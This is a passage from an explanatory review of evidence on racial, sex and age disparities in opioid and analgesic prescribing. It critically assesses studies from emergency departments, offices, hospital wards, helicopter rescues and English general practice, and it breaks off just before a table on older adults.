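The same doctor was therefore about 13% less likely to prescribe an opioid to a Black patient than to a white one, 9% less likely for a Hispanic patient and 23% less likely for an Asian or Pacific Islander patient. All three gaps were statistically significant, but they are smaller than those in emergency departments. The Black and white rates give an odds ratio of about 0.85, compared with the 0.58 that Singhal's team found for back pain in the emergency department. The gaps did not narrow significantly between 2007–2010 and 2011–2014.

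The pattern for NSAIDs was reversed, but these figures are harder to interpret because Ly's data leave out drugs bought without a prescription, such as ordinary ibuprofen. About 78% of the Asian or Pacific Islander patients had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, in addition to Medicare, compared with 15% of white patients. People who pay little for prescribed drugs have a reason to ask for a prescription, while others may buy the drugs at a shop. This probably explains part of the raw 16-point gap between these two groups, which fell to 1.6 points after adjustment.

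Ly also found wider gaps among patients who saw the doctor five or more times for their back. He reasoned that gaps that came only from patients' preferences should narrow with repeated visits, which make it clearer to a doctor that the pain is severe or persistent. In this group, 35.5% of white patients got an opioid, and the rate was 5.2 percentage points lower for Black patients, 11.1 points lower for Hispanic patients and 14.3 points lower for Asian or Pacific Islander patients.

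For Black patients, this argument is weaker than it looks. A gap of 5.2 percentage points from a base of 35.5% is a relative difference of 15%, close to the 13% among all patients. The gap in points grew mainly because doctors prescribed more opioids to everyone who kept coming back, much as the gap in Pletcher's study grew with pain severity. Also, only 329 Black patients came that often, and the confidence interval runs from almost no gap to 10 points. The relative difference did grow sharply for Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, to 31% and 40%.

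Ly suspects that doctors trust some patients less than others. He cites a survey in which primary care doctors were less confident that non-white patients would not manipulate a visit, for example to get controlled drugs, although the patients' opioid misuse rates did not differ by race. In UCLA Health's release *Do doctors treat pain differently based on their patients' race?*, he says the result appears to be "a case of differential treatment of pain or bias by physicians". He also cautions there that the claims data lack physical exam results and that patients of color may have asked for opioids less often, though he knows of no evidence that they did.

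An average gap across 63,494 doctors could come from a few who treat Black and white patients very differently. Dickason and colleagues checked for this at their Midwestern emergency department, where 17 doctors had each seen at least 25 patients with back pain. Sixteen of the 17 gave opioids to a larger share of their white patients than of their Black patients, counting only patients who got pain medicine. The gaps ranged from 9 percentage points higher for Black patients to 50 points higher for white patients, with a mean of 21 points higher for white patients.

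The most extreme gaps are weak evidence, since the doctor with the 50-point gap saw only about 2% of the patients, perhaps ten of them white. But the consistency across doctors is unlikely to be due to chance. If each doctor had been equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more out of 17 would lean toward white patients about once in 7,000 tries. The gap at this hospital therefore did not come from just one or two doctors. Dickason's team did not adjust these figures, so the gap could reflect a habit the doctors shared or some difference between the patients that they all responded to. The white patients with back pain, for instance, had slightly more urgent triage ratings on average.

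The doctors also differed greatly in how often they gave opioids. One gave them to 79% of Black patients and 81% of white patients, and another gave them to 26% of Black patients and 48% of white patients. A Black patient of the first doctor was much more likely to get an opioid than a white patient of the second.

Some comparisons that account for the doctor find no clear gap. *Physician self-identified race and opioid prescription practices in upper extremity injuries*, a study of 8,042 emergency visits by children with arm injuries, found an odds ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.78 to 1.03) for Black children compared with white children. The study adjusted for fracture type, insurance and the clustering of patients by physician. The ratios were almost the same for white doctors (0.92) and non-white doctors (0.89). Dickason's team likewise found that, after adjustment, patients who shared their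 doctor's race were no more or less likely to get an opioid.

### Does 60% of the gap come from individual doctors?

In *Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference, Pain Treatment Satisfaction*, Nguemeni Tiako, Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues (2025) cite Ly for the claim that individual "provider-level discrimination" accounts for about 60% of Black–white disparities in opioid prescriptions for back pain. Ly did report a figure of 60%, but it measures something else.

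Ly found that 40% of the overall difference in opioid prescribing arose because patients saw different doctors, and that 60% remained among patients of the same doctor. His calculation pooled Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander patients and compared them with white patients, so it does not give a figure for Black patients alone.

The separate rates suggest that the figure for Black patients would differ from the pooled one. Their raw gap was 1.2 points, and the adjusted gap among patients of the same doctor was 1.5 points, so it did not shrink. For Asian or Pacific Islander patients the gap fell from 5.8 points to 2.7, and for Hispanic patients from 2.9 to 1.0. This comparison is rough, because the second set of figures also adjusts for illness and income, but it shows that a pooled percentage can be wrong for every group it covers.

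The word "discrimination" is a bigger change, because the 60% is whatever gap remains among patients of the same doctor, including the effects of any differences in pain, examination findings and preferences that Medicare claims don't record. Discrimination could account for all of it or only some. The other 40% could also involve discrimination, if patients' race influences which doctors accept them or how a whole practice prescribes. The figure also covers only older Medicare patients with new back pain in 2007–2014. It would be accurate to say that about 60% of the pooled gap among those patients remained when Ly compared patients of the same doctor.

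### Insurance, region and pharmacies

Opioid prescribing differs less by race in doctors' offices than in emergency departments. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication* (Thompson, Stathi and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 94,422 pain visits from 1999 to 2019 in the National Ambulatory Medical Care Survey, the office-based counterpart of NHAMCS. Doctors prescribed an opioid at 15.6% of visits by Black patients and 14.5% of visits by white patients. After adjustment, Black patients were 0.97 times as likely as white patients to get one, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.07. Thompson's earlier study of emergency departments, covering nearly the same years, found rates of 32% for Black patients and 40% for white patients.

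Other groups did get opioids less often in these offices. The rate was 11.2% for Hispanic patients, compared with 14.8% for non-Hispanic patients. It was 9.7% for a combined group of Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American patients. These gaps barely changed over the two decades.

The office survey and Ly could both be right, because they measured different things. The survey covers patients of all ages and counts continuing prescriptions, whereas Ly followed older people starting treatment. The survey also compares patients of different doctors. If Black patients tend to see doctors who prescribe more, the overall rates can match even when each doctor prescribes less to Black patients. Given Morden's result, groups that receive prescriptions at equal rates may still receive different doses. The survey also lacked race data for about a quarter of the visits and estimated it with a statistical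 model, which may have obscured some differences.

Thompson and colleagues also report figures that can be used to test two common explanations, insurance and region. In their adjusted results, patients with Medicaid were 1.41 times as likely to get an opioid as patients with private insurance, and uninsured patients were 1.30 times as likely. Black and Hispanic patients used Medicaid about twice as often as white and non-Hispanic patients, so their mix of insurance should have raised their opioid rates by about 2% in relative terms.

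Like insurance, region would predict slightly higher opioid rates for minority patients. Patients in the South and West were 1.36 times as likely to get an opioid as patients in the Northeast, and the Midwest fell in between. About 53% of Black patients' visits were in the South, compared with 35% of white patients' visits, but a larger share of white patients' visits were in the West. Weighting the regional rates by where each group lives gives expected rates only 1% to 3% higher for the minority groups. So neither insurance nor region can explain why Hispanic and Asian patients got fewer opioids in these offices.

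Studies of patients with the same type of insurance also find a racial gap. *Opioid utilization after orthopaedic trauma hospitalization among Medicaid-insured adults* followed 86,091 people hospitalized with injuries. Black patients had 13% lower odds than white patients of filling an opioid prescription within 30 days, and Hispanic patients had 28% lower odds. Morden and Ly also studied people with only one type of insurance, traditional Medicare.

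*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Opioid Prescriptions for Patients with Abdominal Pain* (Ahmed, McHenry and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,006 clinic visits by adults from 2006 to 2015. Doctors prescribed opioids at 12% of visits by white patients, 11% by Black patients and 6% by Hispanic patients. In emergency departments, Singhal's team had found the larger gap for Black patients.

Insurance can't contribute much to the 6-percentage-point gap. Ahmed's team suggests it may contribute because 8.3% of Hispanic patients' visits were self-pay or had no recorded insurance, compared with 2.9% of other patients' visits. But even if doctors never gave opioids at such visits, the extra 5 in every 100 would lower the Hispanic rate by less than 1 percentage point.

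Insurance may affect whether patients get an appointment more than what they are prescribed there. Thompson's team notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely to have a primary care doctor and more often go to the emergency department for pain. A survey of office visits doesn't include people who never got an appointment.

Pharmacy stock may be another barrier. Ahmed and colleagues describe two older studies in which pharmacies in minority neighborhoods were less likely than those in white neighborhoods to stock enough opioids. Low stock can directly reduce the number of prescriptions that patients fill, which Medicare claims record. It can affect the number that doctors write, which the office surveys record, only indirectly, such as when a doctor who expects trouble at the pharmacy chooses another drug.

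Poorly stocked pharmacies could create a gap even between two patients of the same doctor, if they live in different neighborhoods. But Ly's results did not change when he controlled for state or zip code, so pharmacy stock probably doesn't explain the gap he found. Recent evidence on pharmacy stock is scarce, and the older studies don't show how many patients went without a drug because pharmacies didn't stock it.

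### Leaving hospital, childbirth and chronic pain

Prescribing at hospital discharge is a useful test because staff have already seen the patients take opioids. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Discharge Opioid Prescribing*, Rambachan, Fang and colleagues (2021) studied 10,953 patients who had taken an opioid in their last 24 hours on the general medical wards of one San Francisco hospital. They excluded patients with cancer pain or sickle cell crises. After adjustment, 47.6% of Black patients, 50.7% of white patients and 55.6% of Asian patients went home with an opioid prescription.

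Black patients' prescriptions were also shorter, at 15.7 days compared with 17.8 for white patients. Rambachan and colleagues calculated these lengths from what each patient had used on the last day in hospital, and got a similar result when they used the instructions on the label. The racial gap in who got a prescription was wider among patients who had not been taking opioids before they came in. Of these patients, 34.9% of Black patients and 40.4% of white patients got one.

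The high rate for Asian patients is surprising, given their low rates in emergency departments and doctors' offices. Selection is one possible explanation. Asian patients had used much less opioid on their last day (a median of 22.5 MME, compared with 60 for white patients), so perhaps the hospital gave them opioids sparingly and those who got any had a stronger need.

But the same pattern appears in a national study without that restriction. Kasanagottu, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Opioid Prescribing on Hospital Discharge*, followed 316,039 Medicare patients aged 65 or older who had filled no opioid prescription in the 90 days before their hospital stay. Compared with white patients, Asian or Pacific Islander patients were 9% more likely to fill an opioid prescription within two days of leaving the hospital, and Black patients were 6% less likely.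 But among patients who filled one, the total dose was 8% lower for Asian or Pacific Islander patients, 7% lower for Hispanic patients and 4% lower for Black patients, after adjustment. So for Asian patients, the direction of the gap depends on the setting and the measure.

The evidence on childbirth is mixed. *Postpartum Opioid Use in the United States* (Miller, Daniels and Heavey, 2025) describes a study of 10,242 patients in which Black and Hispanic women had 27% lower odds than white women of leaving hospital with an opioid prescription, despite reporting more pain. Having a doctor of the same race or ethnicity did not remove the difference. A smaller study, of 416 patients, found no link between race and the number of tablets prescribed.

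The size of such a gap depends on the type of birth. Another study in the review found that 30% of women got an opioid prescription after a vaginal birth and 87% after a cesarean. If the 27% reduction in odds applied equally to both, it would lower the rate by about 6 percentage points for vaginal births and about 4 for cesareans. Prescribing rates varied far more between states, from 7.6% to 53.4% after uncomplicated vaginal births, so a national comparison that ignores where women live could easily make a geographic difference look like a racial one, or hide a racial gap.

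Oliorah and Sansgiry (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities Associated With the Use of Opioids*, analyzed national household survey data from 2016 to 2021 on 7,521 people treated for chronic pain not caused by cancer. They report an adjusted odds ratio for opioid use of 0.7 for Black patients compared with white patients. In the paper's counts, however, Black patients used opioids more often (71 of 1,048, or 6.8%) than white patients did (269 of 4,842, or 5.6%). Adjustment can reverse a gap, but the paper also gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.759 with a confidence interval of 1.240 to 1.686, which is impossible because the interval has to contain the estimate. Until these figures are corrected, the result is weak evidence of a gap in either direction.

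### Cancer pain at the end of life in England

England offers a comparison because patients there don't need insurance to see a family doctor, or general practitioner (GP). The case for opioids is also much stronger for advanced cancer than for back pain, and the long-term risk of dependence matters much less in a patient's last months.

Chukwusa, Law-Clucas and colleagues (2025), in *Ethnic disparities in opioid prescribing for cancer pain*, studied 232,329 adults with cancer who died between 2011 and 2021. They counted the opioid prescriptions GPs issued in the last three months of life, and adjusted for age, sex, type of cancer, other illnesses, region, local deprivation and whether the patient was on a palliative care register. Compared with the rate for white patients, the adjusted prescription rate was 9% lower for Black patients, 7% lower for South Asian patients and 15% lower for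 patients of mixed ethnicity.

The gaps for Black and South Asian patients were larger when the team measured total dose in MME, as the Black–white gap was in Morden's study. Black patients got 17% less than white patients, and South Asian patients got 31% less. The gap for patients of mixed ethnicity was slightly smaller by this measure, at 12%, and not statistically significant. The team could calculate doses only for prescriptions with enough detail, and the intervals are wide. South Asian patients could plausibly have got anywhere from 18% to 41% less than white patients.

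GP records leave out drugs given in hospitals and hospices, and Black and South Asian patients were about 10% more likely to make repeated emergency visits in those months. If they got more of their pain relief in hospital, the GP figures exaggerate the gap in total treatment. But the visits could equally have resulted from poor pain control at home. Chukwusa and colleagues did not have pain scores or the reasons for the visits, so they could not tell which was true.

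## Are women given less pain relief than men?

Audits of language models still cite a small 1990 study as evidence that clinicians undertreat women's pain. *The influence of gender on the frequency of pain and sedative medication* (Calderone, 1990) compared the records of 30 men and 30 women aged 44 to 71 after coronary bypass surgery. Calderone matched the men and women on age, the number of grafts and the part of the body that supplied the grafts. Between 12 and 72 hours after the operation, men got pain medicine significantly more often than women, and women got sedatives significantly more often.

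Calderone counted how often patients got each kind of drug, not how much they got, so two 5 mg doses count twice as much as one 10 mg dose. Later accounts can also overstate her result. *The Girl Who Cried Pain* (Hoffman and Tarzian, 2001) describes a study, apparently Calderone's, as showing that women are more likely to get sedatives "for their pain". Her counts don't show that nurses used sedatives in place of pain medicine, since patients also get sedatives for anxiety or sleeplessness.

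Sixty patients are too few to show much, but later research on surgery found a similar pattern. IASP's *Sex/Gender Biases in Pain Research* (2024) describes a review of studies from 1992 to 2022. Women reported more pain than men after surgery in most of the studies, but got less pain medicine in more than half. *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* (Walker, Pennicott and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that also found women were more likely than men to get anti-anxiety drugs after surgery.

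Most of the larger studies look at emergency care, where women usually get opioids somewhat less often than men who report similar pain. But the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on what the researchers counted and adjusted for.

### Abdominal pain

Chen, Shofer and colleagues (2008), in *Gender Disparity in Analgesic Treatment of Emergency Department Patients*, enrolled 981 adults who came to a Philadelphia emergency department with abdominal pain that had lasted three days or less. Women and men reported nearly the same pain, with average scores of 6.7 and 6.5. But 60% of women and 67% of men got an analgesic, and 45% of women and 56% of men got an opioid. Women who got an analgesic waited a median of 65 minutes for it after reaching the treatment area, compared with 49 minutes for men.

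After adjustment, men were still 13% to 25% more likely than women to get an opioid, which makes women about 12% to 20% less likely. The paper's abstract incorrectly says women were 13% to 25% less likely. Each ratio in that range is adjusted for only one factor. When Chen and colleagues put age, race, pain score and triage urgency into one model, men's odds of getting an opioid were 1.38 times women's, which reduces the gap from 11 percentage points to about 8. The gap in getting any analgesic was no longer statistically significant.

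Urgency is the hardest of these factors to interpret. Triage nurses put 66% of the men and 47% of the women in the two most urgent classes. If the nurses underrated women's pain, adjusting for their ratings hides part of the unequal treatment. But the men may have been sicker. The hospital admitted 43% of the men and 32% of the women. Kidney stones, which are very painful, affected 13% of the men and 4% of the women.

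The opioid gap appeared only in patients under 50, among whom 42% of women and 55% of men got an opioid. Chen's team suggests that doctors may be reluctant to treat pain from gynecological disease, which is more common in younger women. That can explain only a little of the gap, because leaving out all sex-specific diagnoses narrowed the overall gap from 11 percentage points to 9.

Walker and colleagues found the same 16-minute difference in waiting time at a Melbourne hospital in April 2024. Among patients with abdominal pain who got pain medicine, women waited a median of 75 minutes from triage and men waited 59, though the confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 to 31 minutes. About a fifth of each sex got no pain medicine, whereas in Philadelphia women were more likely than men to get none.

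Staff in Melbourne did give injected pain medicine to fewer women (16%) than men (25%), and most of the injected doses were opioids. Among treated patients, 48% of women and 55% of men got an opioid in any form, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Chen's team thought that pregnancy tests and pelvic examinations might delay women's treatment. Pelvic examinations are a weaker explanation in Melbourne, because the hospital studied there sends patients with clear gynecological problems to a women's hospital next door. Women in the Melbourne study had similar pain scores to men, but nurses put 8% of them in the two most urgent triage categories, compared with 13% of men. Walker and colleagues did not adjust for triage category, so differences in urgency could account for some of the delay.

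### Prescriptions to take home

Guzikevits, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2024), in *Sex bias in pain management decisions*, examined the discharge notes of 21,851 emergency patients with pain. Of these, 17,576 were from Israel and 4,275 from the United States, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli study shows doctors less likely to take women's pain seriously*. In Israel, 38% of women and 47% of men got a prescription for pain medicine, compared with 26% of women and 31% of men in the United States (King's College London, *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men*, 2024). Based on these raw rates, women were 19% less likely than men to get a prescription in Israel and 16% less likely in the United States.

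The gap remained after the team adjusted for pain score and many patient, doctor and department characteristics. Hebrew University's *Sex Bias in Pain Management at Emergency Rooms* (2024) adds that the gap appeared at every pain score and in every age group, for both opioids and non-opioids. Concern about opioid side effects or dependence in women would not explain why doctors also prescribed women fewer non-opioids. However, patients can buy some non-opioids without a prescription, so the figures don't show how many women went home without any pain relief.

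Both male and female doctors prescribed less pain relief to women. Chen's team had also found that the doctor's sex made no difference to the gap. Healio's *Women less likely to be prescribed pain medications* (2024) reports that Guzikevits and colleagues propose, as one remedy, having clinicians treat patients of their own sex. These findings cast doubt on that proposal.

Nurses were also 10% less likely to record a pain score for women, and women stayed in the department 30 minutes longer. The missing scores make the adjustment less reliable, because researchers cannot compare patients on scores that nurses did not record. The longer stays are harder to interpret, since they could result from slower treatment or extra tests.

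Guzikevits and colleagues gave 109 nurses a short description of an emergency patient with back pain who rated it 9 out of 10. The descriptions differed only in the patient's sex. Nurses rated the pain as less intense when the patient was a woman. Differences in illness cannot explain that result, but the experiment measured how nurses judged pain, not what treatment they would give.

Other research on clinicians' judgments is mixed. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, a scoping review, found that clinicians more often saw women's pain as exaggerated. But about 1,200 physicians in *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue* rated women's pain slightly higher than men's.

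### Rescue helicopters

The largest of the new studies, *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (Schmidt, Busch and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 106,888 German helicopter rescue missions from 2012 to 2025, each with an emergency physician on board. Women and men had the same average pain score, 4.94. Physicians gave an analgesic to 62.0% of women and 66.9% of men, and an opioid to 50.0% of women and 57.1% of men. Women received less pain relief than men at each level of pain.

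Some of this difference arose because men were more often injured (61% of men and 51% of women), and injured patients were much more likely to get an opioid. After adjustment for injury, overall severity, age and the physician's sex, women's odds of getting an opioid were 0.905 times men's (interval 0.881 to 0.929). If 57% of men get an opioid, this is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7 points before adjustment.

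Differences in the severity of patients' conditions and the type of mission account for about two-thirds of the raw gap in Schmidt and colleagues' figures. Schmidt and colleagues argue that these factors cannot account for the disparity, but their figures support only the narrower claim that they do not account for all of it. The sample is so large that chance is unlikely to explain the small remainder, though unrecorded differences between the patients could contribute to it.

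The physician's sex again made little difference. Female physicians gave an analgesic to 63.4% of women and 68.6% of men, and male physicians to 61.6% and 66.5%.

Throughout the study period, the crews had standard protocols that based treatment on pain scores. Chen's team had suggested that such protocols might reduce the gap between the sexes. The German results suggest that protocols do not remove it entirely, at least when physicians can still decide whom to treat.

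When the crews handed their patients over, only 1.2% of women and 1.0% of men still had severe pain. Women's lower opioid rate therefore did not leave them in noticeably more pain, according to the recorded scores. Women may have responded better to the treatment they received, or some men may have been given opioids they did not need. Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that crews may have recorded the scores inaccurately.

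### Morphine or fentanyl?

For heart pain, the result differs by opioid. *Unequal Relief* (Druck, Al Kurdi and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,168 adults who came to a Utah emergency department with chest pain. All had a diagnosis of a heart attack or a related condition, and a blood test that indicated heart damage. Before adjustment, the shares of women (43.6%) and men (42.0%) who got intravenous morphine did not differ significantly. After adjustment, men's odds of getting morphine were 1.28 times women's (interval 1.04 to 1.57). Fentanyl use did not differ significantly between women and men before or after adjustment.

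Women got less morphine only in the adjusted comparison, probably because it accounted for nitroglycerin, a heart drug that can itself relieve this kind of pain. About 49% of men and 38% of women got nitroglycerin, and patients who got it first had 92% lower odds of getting morphine. On that basis alone, men should have needed morphine less often than women, yet the two rates were almost equal. Women therefore got less morphine than their nitroglycerin use would predict, and this shortfall appears in the adjusted results as a sex difference. Differences in urgency cannot explain why the gap appeared only after adjustment. Men had more urgent triage ratings and urgent patients got more morphine, so adjusting for urgency alone would have made women look better treated relative to men.

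Doctors chose to give women nitroglycerin less often than men, so it is debatable whether a comparison should adjust for it. The adjusted result suggests that doctors did not use morphine to make up for the missing nitroglycerin. But the study had no pain scores, so it cannot show whether women who received neither drug were still in pain.

Druck and colleagues suggest that women who did not get morphine often got fentanyl instead. The equal fentanyl rates for women and men are weak evidence for this, because substitution would tend to make women's rate higher than men's.

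Which drug a study measures can create or hide a gap between men and women. Suppose 40 of 100 men get morphine and another 20 get fentanyl, while 30 of 100 women get morphine and another 30 get fentanyl. A study of morphine alone would find a gap of 10 percentage points, although 60 patients of each sex got an opioid. If 30 women still got morphine but only another 20 got fentanyl, a study of fentanyl alone would find no gap, although 10 fewer women than men got an opioid.

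### Where women get opioids more often

On general hospital wards, women may be less likely to get opioids than comparable men, even though they get them more often overall. *Sex Disparities in Opioid Prescription and Administration on a Hospital Medicine Service* (Yang, Fang and Rambachan, 2024) covers 48,745 stays at a San Francisco hospital between 2013 and 2021. Women got an opioid during 55.7% of their stays and men during 51.8%. But women also reported more pain, and more of them were already taking opioids when they arrived (44% compared with 39%). After adjustment for these and other factors, women's odds of getting an opioid were 13% lower than men's.

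Among patients who got opioids, the adjusted mean dose was 27 MME a day lower for women than for men. Means are unreliable here because a few patients got very large doses. Across all stays, including those without opioids, the mean dose was higher for men (61.5 MME a day compared with 52.3), but the median was higher for women (3.1 compared with 1.4).

Women received an opioid prescription at discharge in 27.5% of stays and men in 23.2%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. The table lists these results alongside those of the emergency studies, with odds ratios inverted where necessary so that all compare women with men.

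| Study and outcome | Women | Men | Adjusted odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, opioid for abdominal pain | 45% | 56% | 0.72 (0.53–0.99) |
| Schmidt, opioid during helicopter rescue | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.91 (0.88–0.93) |
| Druck, morphine for heart pain | 43.6% | 42.0% | 0.78 (0.64–0.96) |
| Yang, opioid on a hospital ward | 55.7% | 51.8% | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) |
| Yang, opioid prescription at discharge | 27.5% | 23.2% | 0.98 (0.91–1.05) |

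Some of the raw rates are higher for women and others are higher for men. The adjusted ratios are all below 1, but the last is indistinguishable from no difference. Most of the adjusted gaps are modest, and each team adjusted for different factors.

National survey data on emergency visits also show women getting opioids slightly more often before adjustment. *The Association Between Patient Visit Demographics and Opioid Analgesic Received* (Richards, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) used 73,983 visits for pain in NHAMCS from 2011 to 2016. Women made 62.9% of the visits at which patients got an opioid and 60.2% of the others. Given the overall opioid rate of 30.2%, these shares imply prescribing rates of about 31% of visits for women and 29% for men.

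This result does not directly contradict the lower rates for women in Guzikevits's American data, because Richards and colleagues counted opioids given in the department as well as prescriptions. They also excluded injuries, which often lead to opioid treatment and bring in more men than women in some settings. And they did not adjust for how much pain patients reported, which may be higher for women. Chen's team cites an earlier emergency study in which women with muscle, bone or joint pain got painkillers more often than men, mainly because they reported more pain.

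Women can also outnumber men among people who get opioid prescriptions. In *A spatiotemporal analysis of opioid prescriptions in Indiana from 2015 to 2019* (Jaimes-Buitron, Adams and colleagues, 2025), women made up 67% of the 107,574 adults under 65 with an opioid prescription in a sample of Indiana Medicaid records. This share alone doesn't show that women were more likely than men to get a prescription. If women also made up 67% of the adults enrolled in Medicaid, the two sexes would have been equally likely to get one.

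Women can get more opioids in total even if they get fewer at each visit, because they have more pain to treat. *The Importance of Gender-Sensitive Health Care in the Context of Pain* (Graf, Simoes and colleagues, 2023) reports that an estimated 54.9% of American women and 48.5% of men had chronic pain in 2010. Women made 61% of the emergency visits for pain in the survey data that Richards and colleagues used.

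Suppose women make 610 of every 1,000 pain visits and men make 390, and doctors prescribe pain medicine at the American rates in Guzikevits's study, 26% for women and 31% for men. Women then get about 159 prescriptions and men about 121. Women receive 57% of the prescriptions, although each woman who comes in is less likely than a man to get one. Chronic pain can widen the difference in totals, because one patient may fill many prescriptions in a year. Prescription counts for a whole population therefore cannot show whether doctors treat a woman and a man with the same complaint equally.

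### Sex, gender and biological differences

Researchers generally use "sex" for biology and "gender" for social roles. Samulowitz, Gremyr and colleagues (2018), in *"Brave Men" and "Emotional Women"*, define sex by anatomy, physiology, genes and hormones, and gender by the conventions, roles and behavior that a culture associates with men and women.

The treatment studies use "sex" and "gender" more loosely. Schmidt's team writes about gender but took it from patients' identity documents, and inferred physicians' gender from their first names. Yang and colleagues used patients' legal sex, which the hospital took from referrals, insurance or driver's licenses. Both teams compared patients listed as female with patients listed as male. This comparison doesn't separate any biological difference in pain or drug response from any difference in how clinicians treat the two groups.

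There is good evidence that biology affects pain. Samulowitz and colleagues report that genes and hormones contribute, and that women's responses to pain vary with the menstrual cycle, pregnancy and oral contraceptives. Expectations matter too. In an experiment they describe, women had a lower threshold and tolerance for painful cold than men, but the differences disappeared when the researchers told participants beforehand that the typical man or woman lasts 30 seconds. Pain scores may therefore reflect what people think is expected of them as well as what they feel, which complicates any comparison of men and women with the same score.

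Men and women may also respond differently to opioids. Graf and colleagues cite evidence that intravenous morphine takes effect more slowly in women and wears off sooner. *Sex Differences in Pain* (American Medical Women's Association, 2025) reports that women may get more relief from drugs such as butorphanol than from morphine, because the two act mainly on different types of opioid receptor. Women also have more nausea and vomiting from opioids. A slower, shorter response would be a reason to give women more morphine, but the side effects would favor giving them less or choosing another drug.

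AMWA also describes a literature review that found women use higher opioid doses than men when clinicians give the drug, but lower doses when patients control a pump. The reviewers speculate that men ask clinicians for pain medicine less readily, and that controlling the drug gives women more relief. Nausea could also lead some women to stop early. A lower dose may therefore be what a woman would choose, but if she stops because of nausea, she may still be in pain.

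## Are older people and children undertreated, or treated differently for good reason?

Age, unlike race, gives a doctor good reason to change a dose of morphine. The same dose lasts longer and acts more strongly in an 85-year-old than in a 30-year-old, and a small child needs only a fraction of the adult dose. Some differences in prescribing between age groups are therefore appropriate, which makes undertreatment harder to recognize.

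### How aging changes the effect of a dose

The kidneys lose capacity steadily through adult life. Mercadante (2024), in *Influence of aging on opioid dosing for perioperative pain management*, estimates that an 80-year-old has about two-thirds of the kidney function they had when younger. This matters for morphine because the liver turns it into several products, one of which is itself a strong painkiller and leaves the body through the kidneys. If this product builds up, the patient can become drowsy or confused, or breathe too slowly. The usual blood test for kidney function measures creatinine, a waste product of muscle, so it can make kidney function look better than it is in older people who have lost muscle, according to *Individualizing Perioperative Analgesia*.

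The liver also shrinks and gets less blood. Mercadante reports that younger patients need 2.9 hours to clear half of a morphine dose, while older patients need 4.5 hours. In a simple model where both take the same dose every four hours and clear a constant share of the drug each hour, 38% of the first dose remains in the younger patient when the second is taken, compared with 54% in the older patient. After several doses, the older patient's peak level is about a third higher.

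Slower drug removal only partly explains why older people may need lower doses. Age barely changes how the body handles fentanyl, but in older people about half the concentration needed in younger people has the same effect on the brain's electrical activity, so Mercadante suggests roughly half the dose. *Chronic pain in the aging adult with sickle cell disease* makes the same point about opioids and sedatives in general, and adds that caution should not lead to undertreatment.

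Mercadante recommends morphine doses 30% to 50% lower for older patients. But people of the same age vary greatly in how much they need, so staff often titrate the drug, giving small doses a few minutes apart until the pain eases or the patient gets sleepy. In studies that used the same titration protocol for young and old surgical patients, both groups got equal relief, needed similar amounts of morphine for their weight and had similar rates of side effects. Their doses differed later, and the older patients got 40% less over the first 24 hours.

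Older patients also take less morphine than younger ones when they control the pump themselves, and report comparable relief. This is good evidence that a lower total dose can be right for them.

### Falls, delirium and other drugs

Opioids can make people unsteady, and a fall that bruises a 40-year-old can break an 80-year-old's hip. Marra, Mazer-Amirshahi and colleagues (2018), in *Opioid Administration and Prescribing in Older Adults in U.S. Emergency Departments (2005–2015)*, cite a Canadian study in which opioids raised the risk of fractures and similar injuries by about 40% in people aged 65 or older. They also cite a pooled analysis in which patients on opioids had 2.5 times the odds of delirium, a sudden state of confusion.

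But pain can also cause falls, and *Emergency Physician Perceptions and Experiences in Acute Pain Management* notes that poorly controlled acute pain in older adults has been associated with delirium. Patients in the worst pain tend to get the most opioids, so observational studies can't easily separate the drug's harm from the pain's.

The best-known American guidance is the Beers Criteria, a list of drugs that people aged 65 or older should usually avoid. An expert panel wrote the 2023 edition, *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®*, which does not cover hospices or the end of life. The panel does not tell doctors to avoid opioids in all older people. It rules out one of them, meperidine, for nearly everyone over 65, and ties its other warnings to particular patients and combinations:

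- People with a history of falls or fractures should avoid opioids, except for severe acute pain.
- For people who have delirium or are at high risk of it, doctors should assess pain with a validated tool and combine several treatments, including some without drugs, to keep opioid use low.
- Doctors should avoid giving opioids together with benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam), because of the risk of overdose. With few exceptions, they should also avoid combining them with gabapentin or pregabalin, two drugs for nerve pain and seizures.
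- Nobody over 65 should take three or more drugs that act on the brain, such as an opioid, an antidepressant and a sleeping pill, because the combination raises the risk of falls.

Non-opioids are not necessarily safer. The Beers panel estimates that NSAIDs cause ulcers, serious bleeding or a perforated gut in about 1% of patients who take them for three to six months, and in 2% to 4% of those who take them for a year. It advises against long-term use unless other treatments fail and the patient can take a stomach-protecting drug. It also advises against NSAIDs for people with very poor kidney function or symptoms of heart failure, and against the NSAID ketorolac for older people in general. A doctor who avoids both opioids and NSAIDs may have little left to offer except acetaminophen.

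The panel uses "avoid" to mean that doctors should use a drug only in unusual circumstances, such as when a safer one has failed. It calls its list "a blunt instrument". The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) adds in a summary that the list cannot distinguish the risks to a frail patient from the risks and benefits to a healthy one of the same age.

When an 82-year-old woman with weak kidneys wakes in pain after surgery, a nurse who starts with 2 mg of intravenous morphine instead of 5, and checks again in five minutes, is treating her well. If the pain persists, the nurse can give more, and the low first dose has delayed relief by only a few minutes.

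Suppose an 88-year-old woman with dementia and a broken hip cries out whenever anyone moves her, but her doctor orders no pain relief for fear of delirium. That is a mistake, because untreated pain may also bring on delirium, and the Beers panel makes an exception for severe acute pain. The doctor could give acetaminophen, a small dose of an opioid or an injection that numbs the nerves around the hip, and watch her closely because of her age and dementia.

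### Whether older adults get treatment

Marra and colleagues used NHAMCS to see how often adults with painful complaints got opioids in American emergency departments. The table gives the share of these visits at which patients got an opioid at the start and end of the period.

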